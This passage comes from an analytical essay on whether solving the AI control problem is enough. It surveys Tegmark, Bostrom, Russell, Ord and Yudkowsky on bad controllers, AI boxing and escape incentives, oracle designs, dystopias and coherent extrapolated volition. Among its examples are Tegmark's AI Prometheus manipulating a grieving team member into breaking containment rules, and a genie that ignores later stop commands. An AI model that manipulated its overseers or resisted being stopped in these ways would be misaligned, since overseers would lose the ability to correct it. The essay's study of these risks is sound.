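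For most of the discussion, Tegmark assumes there is only one enslaved AI. The more its controllers fear an escape, the less of its technology they can use, because they can safely build only what they understand. The Omegas gave up the market for computer games for a related reason. A game needs full access to the player's computer, and they couldn't confine code with that access. As the AI invents more powerful technologies, its controllers have to become wiser at least as fast, which Tegmark calls a "wisdom race". If they fall behind, they may destroy themselves or let the AI break out.

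Tegmark adds that disaster is possible even if neither happens, because the controllers' noble goals may change within a few generations into goals that are horrible for humanity. The long timescale makes this hard to prevent. Elsewhere in the chapter he calculates that if the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war within 10,000 years is about 99.995%. He doesn't apply this reasoning to the controllers, but it applies to them too. If they have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of going irreversibly bad, the chance that they are still well-meaning after 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of staying well-meaning for 10,000 years, they would need a yearly risk of about one in 95,000.

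The risk might fall as an institution ages. But Tegmark notes that most organizations fall apart after years or decades. The Catholic Church, the most durable one he can name, has lasted two thousand years, and its critics accuse it both of changing too little and of having lost its way.

Tegmark concludes that the controllers would need very good governance. He lists four dimensions on which they could fail by going too far in either direction.

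| Dimension | One way to fail | The opposite way to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centralization | A single leader becomes corrupt, or the succession goes wrong | Shared leadership is inefficient |
| Inner threats | A faction or one leader takes over | The group sinks into bureaucracy and splits up |
| Outer threats | Outsiders, or the AI, change the group's values | The group is so closed that it can't learn |
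| Goal stability | Goals drift until a utopia becomes a dystopia | Goals stay fixed while technology changes around them |

Fixing one of these failures can cause another. Suppose a council of nine controls the AI, and the council reacts too slowly in emergencies. Giving its chair special powers would speed it up, but an ambitious chair could use them to abolish the council. If the members worry that their successors will have worse values, they could order the AI to ignore any later change to its instructions. This would prevent the values from drifting but make the members' mistakes permanent.

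The AI appears in the table because it may influence the people who are supposed to control it. In chapter 4, Tegmark imagines Prometheus manipulating Steve, a junior member of the Omega Team whose wife has recently died. It shows him a convincing simulation of her, which begs him to type a reply and then to turn on the camera. He does both, although he knows they are against the rules. An obedient AI wouldn't try to manipulate people like this on its own initiative, but one member of the council could order it to try this on the other eight.

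Council members could also ask the AI how to govern themselves, but even if the advice was excellent, they would still have to want to follow it. Tegmark says that for anyone who likes the enslaved-god scenario, research into lasting forms of governance should be among the most urgent challenges of our time. He thus treats lasting governance as a problem that would remain after engineers had made the AI obey.

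### Whether it would be good for the AI

Tegmark asks whether keeping a superintelligence obedient would be good for the AI as well as for humanity. If the AI has conscious experiences, it might face an eternity of obeying the whims of inferior minds, and what researchers call "boxing" might be solitary confinement. He cites Bostrom's term "mind crime" for making a conscious AI suffer. People have often justified slavery by claiming that slaves are inferior or better off enslaved, and he finds it plausible that people would justify enslaving a superintelligence the same way. But he doesn't assume that they would be wrong, because artificial minds may vary far more than human ones, and some may have no feelings. He discusses three remedies and has a doubt about each.

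One option is to build an AI that has no emotions or that enjoys its servitude. Jeff Hawkins, an AI researcher, argues that the first machines with superhuman intelligence will lack emotions by default, because they will be simpler and cheaper to build that way. But Tegmark thinks that any highly intelligent system with a goal may represent the goal as a set of preferences, and that these may give its existence value and meaning. If so, engineers might be unable to remove whatever makes the system's treatment matter without also removing its intelligence.

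Another remedy, which Tegmark calls the "zombie solution", is to build only AIs that have no consciousness. Researchers would first have to find out what makes an information-processing system conscious. The remedy would also make losing control worse, because an unconscious AI that escaped and killed everyone might spread through a universe in which nobody was left to experience anything. Tegmark considers this arguably the worst scenario imaginable.

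The last is to give the AI a virtual world where it can have inspiring experiences, as long as it devotes a modest share of its computing power to human problems. But the AI could improve that world by getting more computing power from the outside world, which would give it a new incentive to break out.

These worries apply even if the controllers are kind. The council of nine could end poverty, treat everyone fairly and hold free elections for its own seats while its AI, which obeys every instruction, is conscious and miserable. If the AI's misery counts morally, this is not a good outcome, or at least not as good as it looks. The council may not know about the misery, because knowing how to make an AI obey doesn't reveal whether it can suffer, and an AI that always obeys might behave the same way whether or not it was suffering. If the council did find out, it might have to accept a greater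 risk of escape to treat the AI better.

Someone who believes that machines can't be conscious, or who counts an outcome as good if it is good for humans, can reject this argument. Tegmark says only that the AI might suffer. The argument is therefore more speculative than the one about tyrants, whose victims certainly matter. But unlike that one, it applies to futures in which the controllers are decent people and stay decent.

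### The benevolent dictator and 1984

Tegmark doesn't rank his futures, and he asks readers to say online which they prefer. In two of the other futures, no human controls an obedient superintelligence.

In the benevolent-dictator scenario, a superintelligent AI rules. Tegmark suggests this could happen if the Omegas learned how to give Prometheus the goal of a flourishing human society and then handed over control. The AI ends poverty and disease. It divides the Earth into sectors devoted to learning, art, religion, pleasure and so on, and people are initially free to move between them. Everybody wears the security bracelet from the tyrant's police state, or an implanted version of it, which can still watch, punish and kill the wearer. Most people are content with this. The AI uses much the same technology as the tyrant but has very different goals.

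Some people under Tegmark's benevolent dictator still wish that humans had more say in shaping their society, but they keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. Others find their lives pleasant but meaningless. An enslaved god lets humans govern themselves but leaves everyone exposed to whoever controls it, a danger the benevolent dictator removes by taking all control away from humans. Tegmark therefore doesn't present a machine with good goals as a complete answer either.

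In the scenario Tegmark calls "1984", nobody ever builds a superintelligence, because a worldwide surveillance state bans the research. Tegmark thinks such a state could use machine learning far below the human level to find suspected troublemakers. He mentions a former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, the East German secret police, who recalled being able to tap only forty phones at a time. The state in the scenario has no dictator. Its citizens use the technology to keep one another in check, and nobody can change the rules. The state lasts many millennia.

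No AI can escape in this world and the control problem never comes up, but people still live under a tyranny. The scenario also limits the argument about the police. Human police protect people only if they can refuse orders, and a state that has everyone watching everyone else may not need robots to stop them from refusing.

One of the worst uses of an obedient AI in Tegmark's scenarios appears under the heading "Reversion", though he doesn't discuss it as a case of bad controllers. After the Omegas have taken over the world, an engineered pandemic kills billions of people, including everyone who knows anything about science or technology, and leaves about 100 million alive. Robots controlled by Prometheus raze the cities, and a thermonuclear explosion then destroys the last robots and Prometheus itself. Tegmark doesn't say outright who gives the orders, but it is presumably the Omegas,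 whom their chief executive had picked for their commitment to helping humanity. The purpose is to give humanity more than a thousand years without worries about AI or totalitarianism. Prometheus apparently obeys even the orders that require its own destruction.

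## Warnings about the controller in Bostrom, Russell and Ord

Tegmark devotes whole scenarios to what the owner of an obedient superintelligence might do. Bostrom's most direct warning about this danger is two sentences in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, in a discussion of which type of superintelligence would be safest to build. Russell has a page on villains and two more on people who grow helpless, and Ord has a few paragraphs on tyranny. Not all of these passages concern an obedient AI.

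### The operator of an oracle

Bostrom calls a superintelligence that only answers questions an oracle, and he sees many advantages in the design. Builders can confine an oracle more easily than a machine that acts in the world, and they can give it a simple goal, such as answering one question truthfully and then stopping. They reset it before each new question, so that it has no reason to manipulate people into asking easier ones. Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful, for example by supplying a mathematical proof that is very hard to find but that a simple program can check. People could also build several oracles with slightly different code, prevent them from communicating, and read an answer only when all of them agree. There are many ways to lie, so oracles that can't coordinate would probably agree only on the truth.

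All these precautions protect people from the oracle, but not from the person asking the questions. Bostrom warns that someone could misuse an oracle "even if the oracle itself works exactly as intended". He says it would be a source of immense power and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. This power "might be illegitimate", and the operator might not use it for the common good. He makes these points about power in two sentences, with just over forty words in total. He doesn't say who the operator is, what the operator wants or whether the harm would be permanent, though someone who dominated the world could presumably try to make it so.

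Answers alone could make someone this powerful because, as Bostrom explains, an oracle can substitute for a machine that acts. An operator who wants something done can ask for the easiest way to do it and follow the instructions, or ask for the source code of another machine that will do it. For example, a general who wanted to seize the capital could ask for a plan that would work, and the oracle could supply it from inside its sealed room.

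Bostrom mentions two safeguards in the same paragraph. One is a protocol that determines which questions people ask, in what order, and who sees the answers. The other is an oracle that refuses to answer if it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe under some rough definition. A protocol restrains the operator only if someone else can enforce it. Whether the oracle refuses depends on how catastrophe is defined, so it might refuse to help with mass killing but still help with a bloodless coup. An operator who wrote the definition himself could leave out his own plans.

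Bostrom also says that using an oracle could be extremely dangerous for the operator herself, a subject he mostly leaves to chapter 13. Later in chapter 10 he gives an example in which a user asks for a plan to achieve some outcome, follows it, and gets a result that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. In a table comparing types of system, he notes that oracles offer only limited protection against "foolish use by operator". A controller therefore needs good judgement as well as good intentions.

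The misuse of oracles was a familiar worry at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Its paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions in passing that owners could use oracles in selfish or destructive ways, before discussing whether the oracle itself is dangerous. Bostrom also writes mostly about the machine, but he takes the danger from the operator into account when judging which machine to build.

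### Whether a sovereign protects better

Bostrom compares oracles with two other types of superintelligence. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range goals.

Bostrom thinks the owner's ability to tell a genie to stop makes it little safer than a sovereign. If something has gone badly wrong and the genie's final goal has become to carry out its current command, it will ignore any later one. Genies and sovereigns can also be hard to tell apart. A well-designed genie would act like what Bostrom calls a "super-butler", following the spirit of a command rather than its literal wording. A sovereign whose only goal was to do what its owner would have commanded would behave in much the same way.

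Bostrom concludes that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ less in what they could ultimately do than in the precautions that builders can take. If only those precautions mattered, an oracle would be safer than a genie, and a genie would be safer than a sovereign, which builders can't confine at all. But he says people should also consider how someone might use the system. Oracles and genies give enormous power to whoever controls them. Builders could design a sovereign to give no person or group special influence over the outcome, and to resist attempts to change its agenda.

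They could even give the sovereign the goal of doing whatever is fairest and morally right, without knowing in advance what that would involve. Bostrom compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. He suggests that if no one knows who will gain, people may find it easier to agree on the project and have less reason to fight over it.

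A machine that acts on its own goals, which Bostrom calls a sovereign, can protect people from a bad operator better than a genie, which takes orders. In his table, Bostrom describes a sovereign as "not vulnerable to hijacking by operator" once activated. But he also lists it as a potential source of great power for its sponsor. The protection comes from fixing the machine's goals, and the sponsor may choose them. If a dictator built a sovereign to keep his family in power, rebels who captured the control room could not change its goal, whereas they could have given a genie new orders.

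People are at risk from anyone who ever gains control of a genie, while with a sovereign the risk comes from whoever sets its goals at the start. Whoever sets a sovereign's goals may also have only one chance to get them right. Bostrom says this is true of every type of AI he discusses, though possibly less so of oracles and genies.

How these dangers balance depends on how likely the operator is to misuse an oracle. Suppose an oracle has a 10% chance of a technical disaster and a sovereign has a 25% chance, and that the sovereign removes the danger from bad operators entirely and has a well-meaning sponsor (all these assumptions are invented). If *p* is the chance that the operator misuses a working oracle, the oracle is safer only if

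0.9 × (1 − *p*) > 0.75,

which means that *p* must be less than one in six. With a less trustworthy operator, the sovereign is the safer choice even though it is more than twice as likely to go wrong technically.

Bostrom gives no such figures, but he reasons in the same way at the end of the chapter. He concludes that it is not easy to say whether an oracle or a sovereign is safer. Builders can use more methods to control an oracle, he says, but its operator "might be corrupted or might apply the power unwisely". This concern matters only if controlling the AI is not enough for a good outcome.

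Bostrom makes the point more generally at the start of chapter 11. He says that if a superintelligence establishes a singleton, what happens next depends almost entirely on the singleton's values, and the outcome could be very good or very bad. Those values depend on whether people solved the control problem and, to the extent that they did, "on the goals of the project that created the singleton". Here Bostrom comes close to denying that solving control is enough, at least if one project wins. He doesn't elaborate, because the chapter is about worlds in which no single project wins.

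### Villains who reject safe designs

In his last chapter, "Problem Solved?" (chapter 10), Russell warns that things could still go badly even if people succeed in building provably beneficial AI. Such AI would remove the risk of losing control over superintelligent machines and could lead to a golden age. But villains like those in James Bond films may get around the safeguards, and even if humanity survives that, people may slowly become feeble as they leave more to machines.

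Russell discusses villains in a section called "Misuse", which is about a page long. Just before it, he imagines rules under which developers could sell software or connect it to the internet only if it followed a design proved to be safe. He says the software industry would find such rules painful, but they would be intolerable for "Dr. Evil, plotting world domination in his secret underground bunker". Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have an incentive to evade the rules so that they could use intelligent machines to control weapons or to plan and commit crimes.

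Up to this point the villain resembles Tegmark's tyrannical chief executive. But Russell says the danger is "not so much that the evil schemes would succeed" as that they would fail because the villains would lose control of badly designed machines, especially ones with evil objectives and access to weapons. At the start of the chapter, he also has the villains unleash "uncontrollable superintelligences". His worry is therefore mainly about disobedient AI. The villain matters because he ignores the solution to the control problem, which someone might do however good the solution was.

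A villain could build a machine that was uncertain about preferences in the way Russell recommends but served only the villain's. It would ask him what he wanted, act cautiously when he was unclear, and let him switch it off. These features make the machine safe for whoever it serves, and they would work as well for one person as for billions. Russell doesn't consider this possibility in "Misuse", though by writing "not so much" he allows that some evil schemes might succeed. He may expect the villain to fail because, as he argues in chapter 7, a machine with a fixed objective can't be trusted to stop when told to. A machine that served everyone's preferences would be controllable but useless for conquering the world.

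The remedies Russell discusses fit the worry about losing control. The first is policing, which he expects to be difficult because people are already failing to contain malware and cybercrime. He cites an estimate of more than two billion victims and a cost of about $600 billion a year. Highly intelligent malware would be much harder to defeat. Some people, including Bostrom, have proposed using beneficial superintelligent systems to detect and destroy malicious ones. Russell would use whatever tools were available, but he isn't reassured by the thought of humans hiding in bunkers while superintelligences fight. He would rather stop malicious AI early, beginning with an international campaign against cybercrime and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty.

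Russell hopes that such a campaign would also teach people that creating uncontrolled AI is "in the long run a suicidal act", comparable to creating organisms that cause pandemics. This might deter a villain who expected to lose control of his machine, but not one who had good reason to think it would obey him. Russell doesn't say whether the harm would be permanent, but the comparison with suicide suggests he means something close to extinction.

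Elsewhere in the chapter, Russell comes closer to the danger of obedient AI. He writes that in far too many countries, government is "simply a means for one group of people to impose its will on others". A page later he says that the main companies and governments in AI have somewhat different interests but all want to keep control over their systems, and he treats this as a basis for cooperation. It may well be one, but he doesn't connect it to his remark about government. An oppressive government would also want to keep control over its AI, and the people it oppresses would be no better off if it succeeded.

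### Machines that serve people too well

The rest of the chapter, about two pages, concerns a danger that could arise without anyone intending harm. Each generation has to learn from the one before how to run civilization. Russell estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived on Earth and that they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. If machines could store the knowledge and run things by themselves, people would no longer have a practical reason to make this effort. Any one person might think it pointless to spend years learning what machines already know, but if everyone thought so, humanity would lose its autonomy.

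Russell illustrates this with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". Its characters live inside a machine that meets all their needs, and they gradually forget how it works. When it starts to fail, nobody can repair it. In Russell's version, the machines might never fail, and people would become like passengers on a cruise ship that sails forever. He says the change would be very hard to reverse.

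Well-designed machines might see the danger and refuse to help. Russell agrees that they might insist on people keeping control and responsibility, but he thinks people may overrule them. Obedient machines would then contribute to the decline. A machine that refused to be overruled could prevent it, but people would have lost the power over machines that Russell wants them to keep.

Russell's account of enfeeblement is better evidence than his villain that he thought control was not enough. The machines follow the safe design and serve everybody, and nobody means any harm, yet the future is much worse than it could have been. His machines understand the value of autonomy but give way because people insist, so the fault lies with the people who overrule them. This answers the objection that a machine that really understood people's preferences would give enough weight to their autonomy, and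 that enfeeblement would therefore show that the machine had failed.

Russell thinks the solution is cultural rather than technical. People would have to learn to value ability and independence over comfort, in "a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos". He says this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. At the end of chapter 9, he had warned that such engineering was risky and called for "extreme caution". His remedy therefore raises the question of the controller again, because someone would have to decide what everybody else should learn to want.

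### Dystopias and who wants them

Ord's main warning about bad rulers is in chapter 5 of *The Precipice*, in a discussion of dystopias separate from his pages on AI. He defines an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form", and he distinguishes three types: undesired dystopias, which nobody living in them wants; enforced dystopias, which only some want; and desired dystopias, which most want.

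*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Ord's account of the enforced type. The wrongdoer is a totalitarian state that gains control of the whole world, a possibility that writers such as George Orwell raised in the twentieth century. Ord treats the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can become a great power while keeping extreme control over its citizens. He doubts that either ruler had the means to make his regime last, and he is unsure whether either aimed to control the entire world.

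Only two sentences in Ord's passage mention AI. He says that AI could automatically monitor everything that happens in public, in physical places and online, and that this might make regimes far more stable. He adds that technology helps people rebel too, for example through the internet and encrypted messages. He thinks the balance might stay as it is or shift towards freedom, but he sees a "credible chance" that it will shift towards control. He proposes no remedy in this passage.

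Ord therefore ties the enforced dystopia to political power in general and treats AI as one of several tools a state could use. The monitoring systems would have to do what the regime wanted, so obedient AI plays a part. But they wouldn't need to be superintelligent, and he doesn't ask what would happen if researchers learned to make much more capable machines obey. Allan Dafoe connects AI to totalitarianism more directly in a research agenda on AI governance, which 80,000 Hours also quotes. He lists robust totalitarianism among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, and mentions autonomous weapons, lie detection and social manipulation as well as surveillance.

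Ord is more precise about permanence than Bostrom or Russell. In another passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he says that a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if entering it destroyed almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future, even if people could break out of it or it doesn't last for millions of years. Ord would call a tyranny a dark age if it fell after five hundred years and left people with as good a chance as they had before, but an existential catastrophe if it lasted until an asteroid killed everyone.

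The economist Bryan Caplan considered how long a totalitarian regime could last in an essay for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book Bostrom co-edited. As 80,000 Hours summarise his argument, such regimes have ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a new leader relaxed the system, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. News of better conditions elsewhere encouraged these reforms. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours, and technology that lengthened a leader's life would delay the succession. Caplan put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%. 80,000 Hours think it is much lower, since most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't last forever.

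An obedient superintelligence could make it matter less who succeeds a ruler. A ruler who built what Bostrom calls a sovereign could give it his own goals, and it would keep pursuing them after his death, whatever his successor wanted. Its resistance to tampering, which Bostrom values because it protects against corrupt operators, would then prevent reform.

Machines that serve their owners faithfully could also lead to a dystopia in which most people are poor. Bostrom describes something close to this in chapter 11, where many AIs compete, machines do nearly all the work, and people live on the income from their property. He notes that if the control problem had been completely solved, people could have machines manage their savings without any conflict of interest, and would earn as good a return as the machines themselves. But a group whose population grew faster than its wealth would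 still become poorer until its members could barely survive. Groups that limited their numbers might stay rich, unless governments kept redistributing their wealth to the groups that didn't.

In what Ord calls a desired dystopia, most people are content with a world that has lost nearly all its value. A machine that gave people what they wanted would help create such a world. Russell's cruise ship might therefore be a desired dystopia if its passengers enjoyed the voyage and their lives had lost enough value because of it.

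Ord says less about bad controllers in his pages on AI. In his main argument, he comes closest in the passage reposted as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, where he mentions developers who put winning wars or making profits first. He is explaining there how machines with the wrong goals could escape human control, so he is probably thinking of a general who loses control of his AI rather than one who uses it to win. Near the end of these pages, he briefly mentions the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI as a further risk, but doesn't say who would misuse it or how.

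### How explicit the three authors are

| Danger | Who causes it | Does the AI obey? | Is the harm permanent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse of an oracle | Its operator | Yes | Not stated |
| Villains who reject safe designs | Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations | Mostly not | Not stated |
| Enfeeblement | Nobody in particular | Yes | Very hard to reverse |
| Enforced dystopia | A totalitarian state | Yes, but it may be far from superintelligent | Yes, by definition |

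Bostrom warns most explicitly about an obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands, saying that its operator may do harm even though the machine works as intended. Russell describes his wrongdoer more vividly but expects him to lose control. Russell's explicit warning about machines that work well is about the weakness of the people they serve. Ord says explicitly that a tyranny could ruin humanity's future, but he is much less explicit about what part obedient AI would play in it.

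The length of a passage is weak evidence of how firmly its author held a view. People often state briefly what they think is obvious, and Bostrom calls the operator's power an "obvious dimension" of the problem. But an author can also add a brief caveat as a formality and then forget it. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would change if the author had left the passage out.

At the end of chapter 10, Bostrom doubts that an oracle is safer than a sovereign, and he would have no clear reason to doubt it without the danger from operators. He raises this danger in four places in the fourteen-page chapter: the section on oracles, the comparison with genies and sovereigns, the table and the closing paragraphs. His admission in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong is therefore less of a worry here than it would be for an isolated sentence.

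Russell's proposal for designing AI does not depend on his section "Misuse". But his final chapter gives misuse by villains and human enfeeblement as the two reasons why success might not lead to a golden age, so he can hardly have considered them minor. Ord's argument about AI does not depend on the enforced dystopia either, but he calls it the most familiar type of dystopia, and his account of how humanity could lose its potential would be incomplete without it. This suggests that he held a firm view about tyranny, but it is unclear how much he thought obedient AI would contribute to it.

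In these passages, all three write mostly about what "may", "might" or "could" happen, so they may have been sure that a bad controller was possible without thinking it likely. None of them estimates how often a controller would turn out to be bad. But Bostrom's comparison implies that he took the risk seriously, because a tiny chance of a bad operator could hardly have outweighed the technical advantages of an oracle.

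## Machine designs that decide whose interests count

Bostrom ends chapter 12 by remarking that people who knew how to give a superintelligence any values they liked would still have to decide which ones. In chapter 13, he considers that decision by supposing that people have solved the control problem and can load any goal. He warns that they risk "an existential moral calamity" if they lock in their present convictions, so he evidently did not think control was enough. He has mistaken people in mind rather than wicked ones, but one remedy he discusses would also limit what a wicked controller could do.

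The remedy is to give the machine a goal that refers to everyone's wishes, so that its makers' wishes count no more than anyone else's. In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers a machine that weighs everyone's preferences, which would have much the same effect. Once running, either machine would serve humanity, whoever had paid for it. But someone has to choose to build such a machine, and that person may prefer one that serves their own interests.

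### What humanity would want

Bostrom doubts that people could state the right goal directly. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. People in earlier centuries also accepted slavery and watched torture for entertainment. Even if builders decided that only pleasure matters, they would still need to know, for example, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. He therefore suggests letting the AI do some of the work of choosing the goal. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

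An AI with this goal would do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky illustrates the first condition with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. Thinking faster also covers thinking better, as when someone with another week to consider a problem would find a simpler solution. For the third condition, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan, so the AI would not count the murder as something Fred wants. Under the last condition, the AI would work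 out how people would influence one another as they matured, instead of extrapolating each person alone.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes broadly agreed and where it could predict them with some confidence. Yudkowsky says a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. One objection is that nobody could blend all the world's moral codes into one, and that nobody would like the result. Bostrom replies that the AI wouldn't have to blend them. People with different favourite dishes can agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, and the AI could prevent poisoning and let people decide what to cook.

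Yudkowsky meant the procedure to run once and then replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to want. Bostrom explains that the replacement could be an AI that supervises everyone, a democratic world government, or an endowment of resources for each person. If humanity would rather have no such machine, the AI should shut itself down. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed choosing "something nice to do with the AI" as a problem separate from the technical ones, and he compared builders who fail at this last step to revolutionaries who win power and then wreak havoc. Tegmark's rough summary, that Yudkowsky and others thought "we're all set" once an AI had learned and adopted our goals, therefore needs careful reading.

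### Whose wishes count

Bostrom calls the people whose wishes go into the procedure the extrapolation base. He says that answering "everybody" leaves open whether to include fetuses, patients with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. One option is to start with all adults alive when work on the AI begins, and let their extrapolated volition decide whom to add. The people included may still want to protect groups that are left out. But if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds, and Bostrom says the result might be "morally rotten".

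A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives two kinds of reason for including all living people and nobody else. One is decency, because it would be unfair to ignore small children and uncontacted tribes, who have no say over the project but will live in the future it creates. The other is political. Animals and the dead can't withdraw their support or get angry, so the project doesn't need to include them at the start. A tyrant's subjects may not be able to withdraw their support either, in which case only the appeal to decency would protect them.

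Including everyone doesn't guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The rest might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to forbid it in advance. He says that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into the machine, he would get at least three of them wrong, and that by imposing them he would be taking over the world. The main safeguard he considers is a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. An AI could therefore carry out the procedure as intended and still produce a terrible future, though the fault would lie with most of humanity instead of one controller.

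Bostrom also considers telling the AI to work out what is morally right and do it, so that nobody would have to decide whose wishes count. But if the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce it, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep one galaxy for people and leave a hundred billion others for pleasure.

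### Reasons to give up control

One of Yudkowsky's arguments against a bad controller is that a few programmers should not hijack the destiny of humankind. If their AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, they would control the whole future. Yudkowsky calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" who have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He would test any proposal for dividing influence by deleting the name of the person who makes it. If a man called Dennis thinks it fair that he should own the world, his proposal fails the test because, without his name, it gives no reason why the owner should be Dennis.

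Yudkowsky also argues that coherent extrapolated volition would give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. The builders would gain no extra influence over the outcome, and people with opposite beliefs could each hope to be proved right. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Each would hate the other's ideal society, and neither would like a compromise such as letting girls go to school only up to the ninth grade. But each is convinced that people who knew more and had fewer prejudices would agree with him, so both might accept coherent extrapolated volition.

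Bostrom doesn't think this would remove every motive to fight. A selfish group might try to enlarge its share by keeping others out of the extrapolation base. It might argue that whoever funded the AI deserves to own the outcome. He thinks this is probably false, because the project imposes an enormous risk on everyone else, and only a stake in the benefits could compensate them. The group could also claim that large parts of humanity are too wicked to include. He answers that the people most eager to exclude others may be unusually wicked themselves. Even groups that sincerely wanted the same thing might fight if each believed that the other's version of it would not work.

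### Rewards and vetoes for sponsors

A sponsor who gets only the same share as everyone else may not think the project worth funding. Bostrom therefore considers writing rewards for contributors into the AI's goal, which he calls "incentive wrapping". The AI could give some people extra resources, or give their wishes extra weight. The terms could be subtle because a superintelligence would interpret them. For example, programmers could be rewarded according to how much each had raised the project's chance of success, rather than paid for hours worked or bugs fixed. The terms might also cover contributors who had died. Bostrom accepts that the AI would then carry out only an approximation of humanity's volition. He doesn't say how large the rewards should be.

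A hypothetical sponsor has one chance in ten of winning a race and keeping everything. If he values influence in proportion to its size, he will refuse any agreement that gives him less than a tenth of the future. Ten such sponsors would demand all of it, leaving nothing for the other eight billion people. A sponsor who mainly wants a long and luxurious life would accept far less, since a single galaxy would be more than he needed. Rewards can therefore win over a greedy sponsor, but not one who wants to rule over other people, because he would accept only the power that the design is meant to deny him.

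A commenter on the Arbital page objects that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the commenter writes, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. This would probably keep the peace better than equal weights, but it would give the largest shares to those most able to disrupt the agreement, who may not have the best values.

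Sponsors might also ask to see the result before committing themselves to it. In Bostrom's example, builders first create an oracle that predicts what the finished AI would do, which could reveal a disastrous error. But someone like the Taliban member, who had agreed because he expected to be proved right, might withdraw if he saw that he had lost. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the reviewer a simple veto that can be used only a few times before the whole project ends. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, which he says gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. (Choosing freely among *n* outcomes takes log₂ *n* bits, so sixteen attempts would give them four.)

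Arbital describes a more elaborate veto. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would choose. The contributors' extrapolated volition, weighted by contribution, then accepts or rejects the result but can't amend it. If they reject it, the AI tries again after removing the parts of anyone's volition that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. A bad sponsor could use such a veto to prevent a good outcome but not to get the outcome he wants. After the shutdown, though, he would still have the team and the technology, and could start again with a different goal.

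### Loyal and impartial machines

Under Russell's three principles, a machine should satisfy human preferences, but people's preferences conflict, and in chapter 9 Russell asks what the machine should do about this. He begins with a robot, Robbie, that pays attention only to what its owner, Harriet, wants. If Harriet cares nothing for other people, Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for her. Holding her strictly liable for the harm would only make Robbie act undetectably. Even if a rule prevented outright crimes, Robbie would still push in at the checkout and find countless other legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, which would become intolerable on a large scale. Russell says human beings mostly leave such loopholes alone because they have some grasp of morality or aren't clever enough to find them.

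This passage is closer to Bostrom's warning about the operator of an oracle than Russell's Bond villain example is. The villain loses control of his machine, while Robbie works perfectly and the fault lies with Harriet. Russell describes theft and queue-jumping rather than tyranny, but the same reasoning applies to a government whose loyal machines look for legal ways to weaken its opponents. He concludes that it seems difficult to make a loyal AI work unless it also considers other people's preferences.

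Russell also sees a problem at the other extreme. Nobody would buy a robot that cared about all human beings equally, because it would spend its time helping strangers in greater need than its owner. Companies therefore wouldn't build such robots, and no one would benefit from them. He suggests that the robot, Robbie, should have some extra loyalty to its owner, Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid. Society might also have to compensate her when Robbie helped other people.

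In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet's interests could bring back the stealing and queue-jumping. For example, if Robbie gives Harriet's time three times the weight of a stranger's, it will push into a queue to save her ten minutes whenever this delays the others by less than thirty minutes in total. Laws would have to deal with whatever stealing and queue-jumping remained.

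Hanson also thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If almost everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, and loyal robots would cause no more trouble than clever human servants do. This is a good answer to Russell's example, but it depends on the robots being roughly equal. The claim that solving control is enough also has to hold when one controller's machine is far ahead of the others, and then no other robot could stop it.

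### Alice, Bob and malice

Weighing everyone's preferences is harder than it sounds, because people have preferences about one another. Russell handles this by separating a person's own well-being from her feelings about other people's. For two people, Alice and Bob, Alice's utility is

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B,

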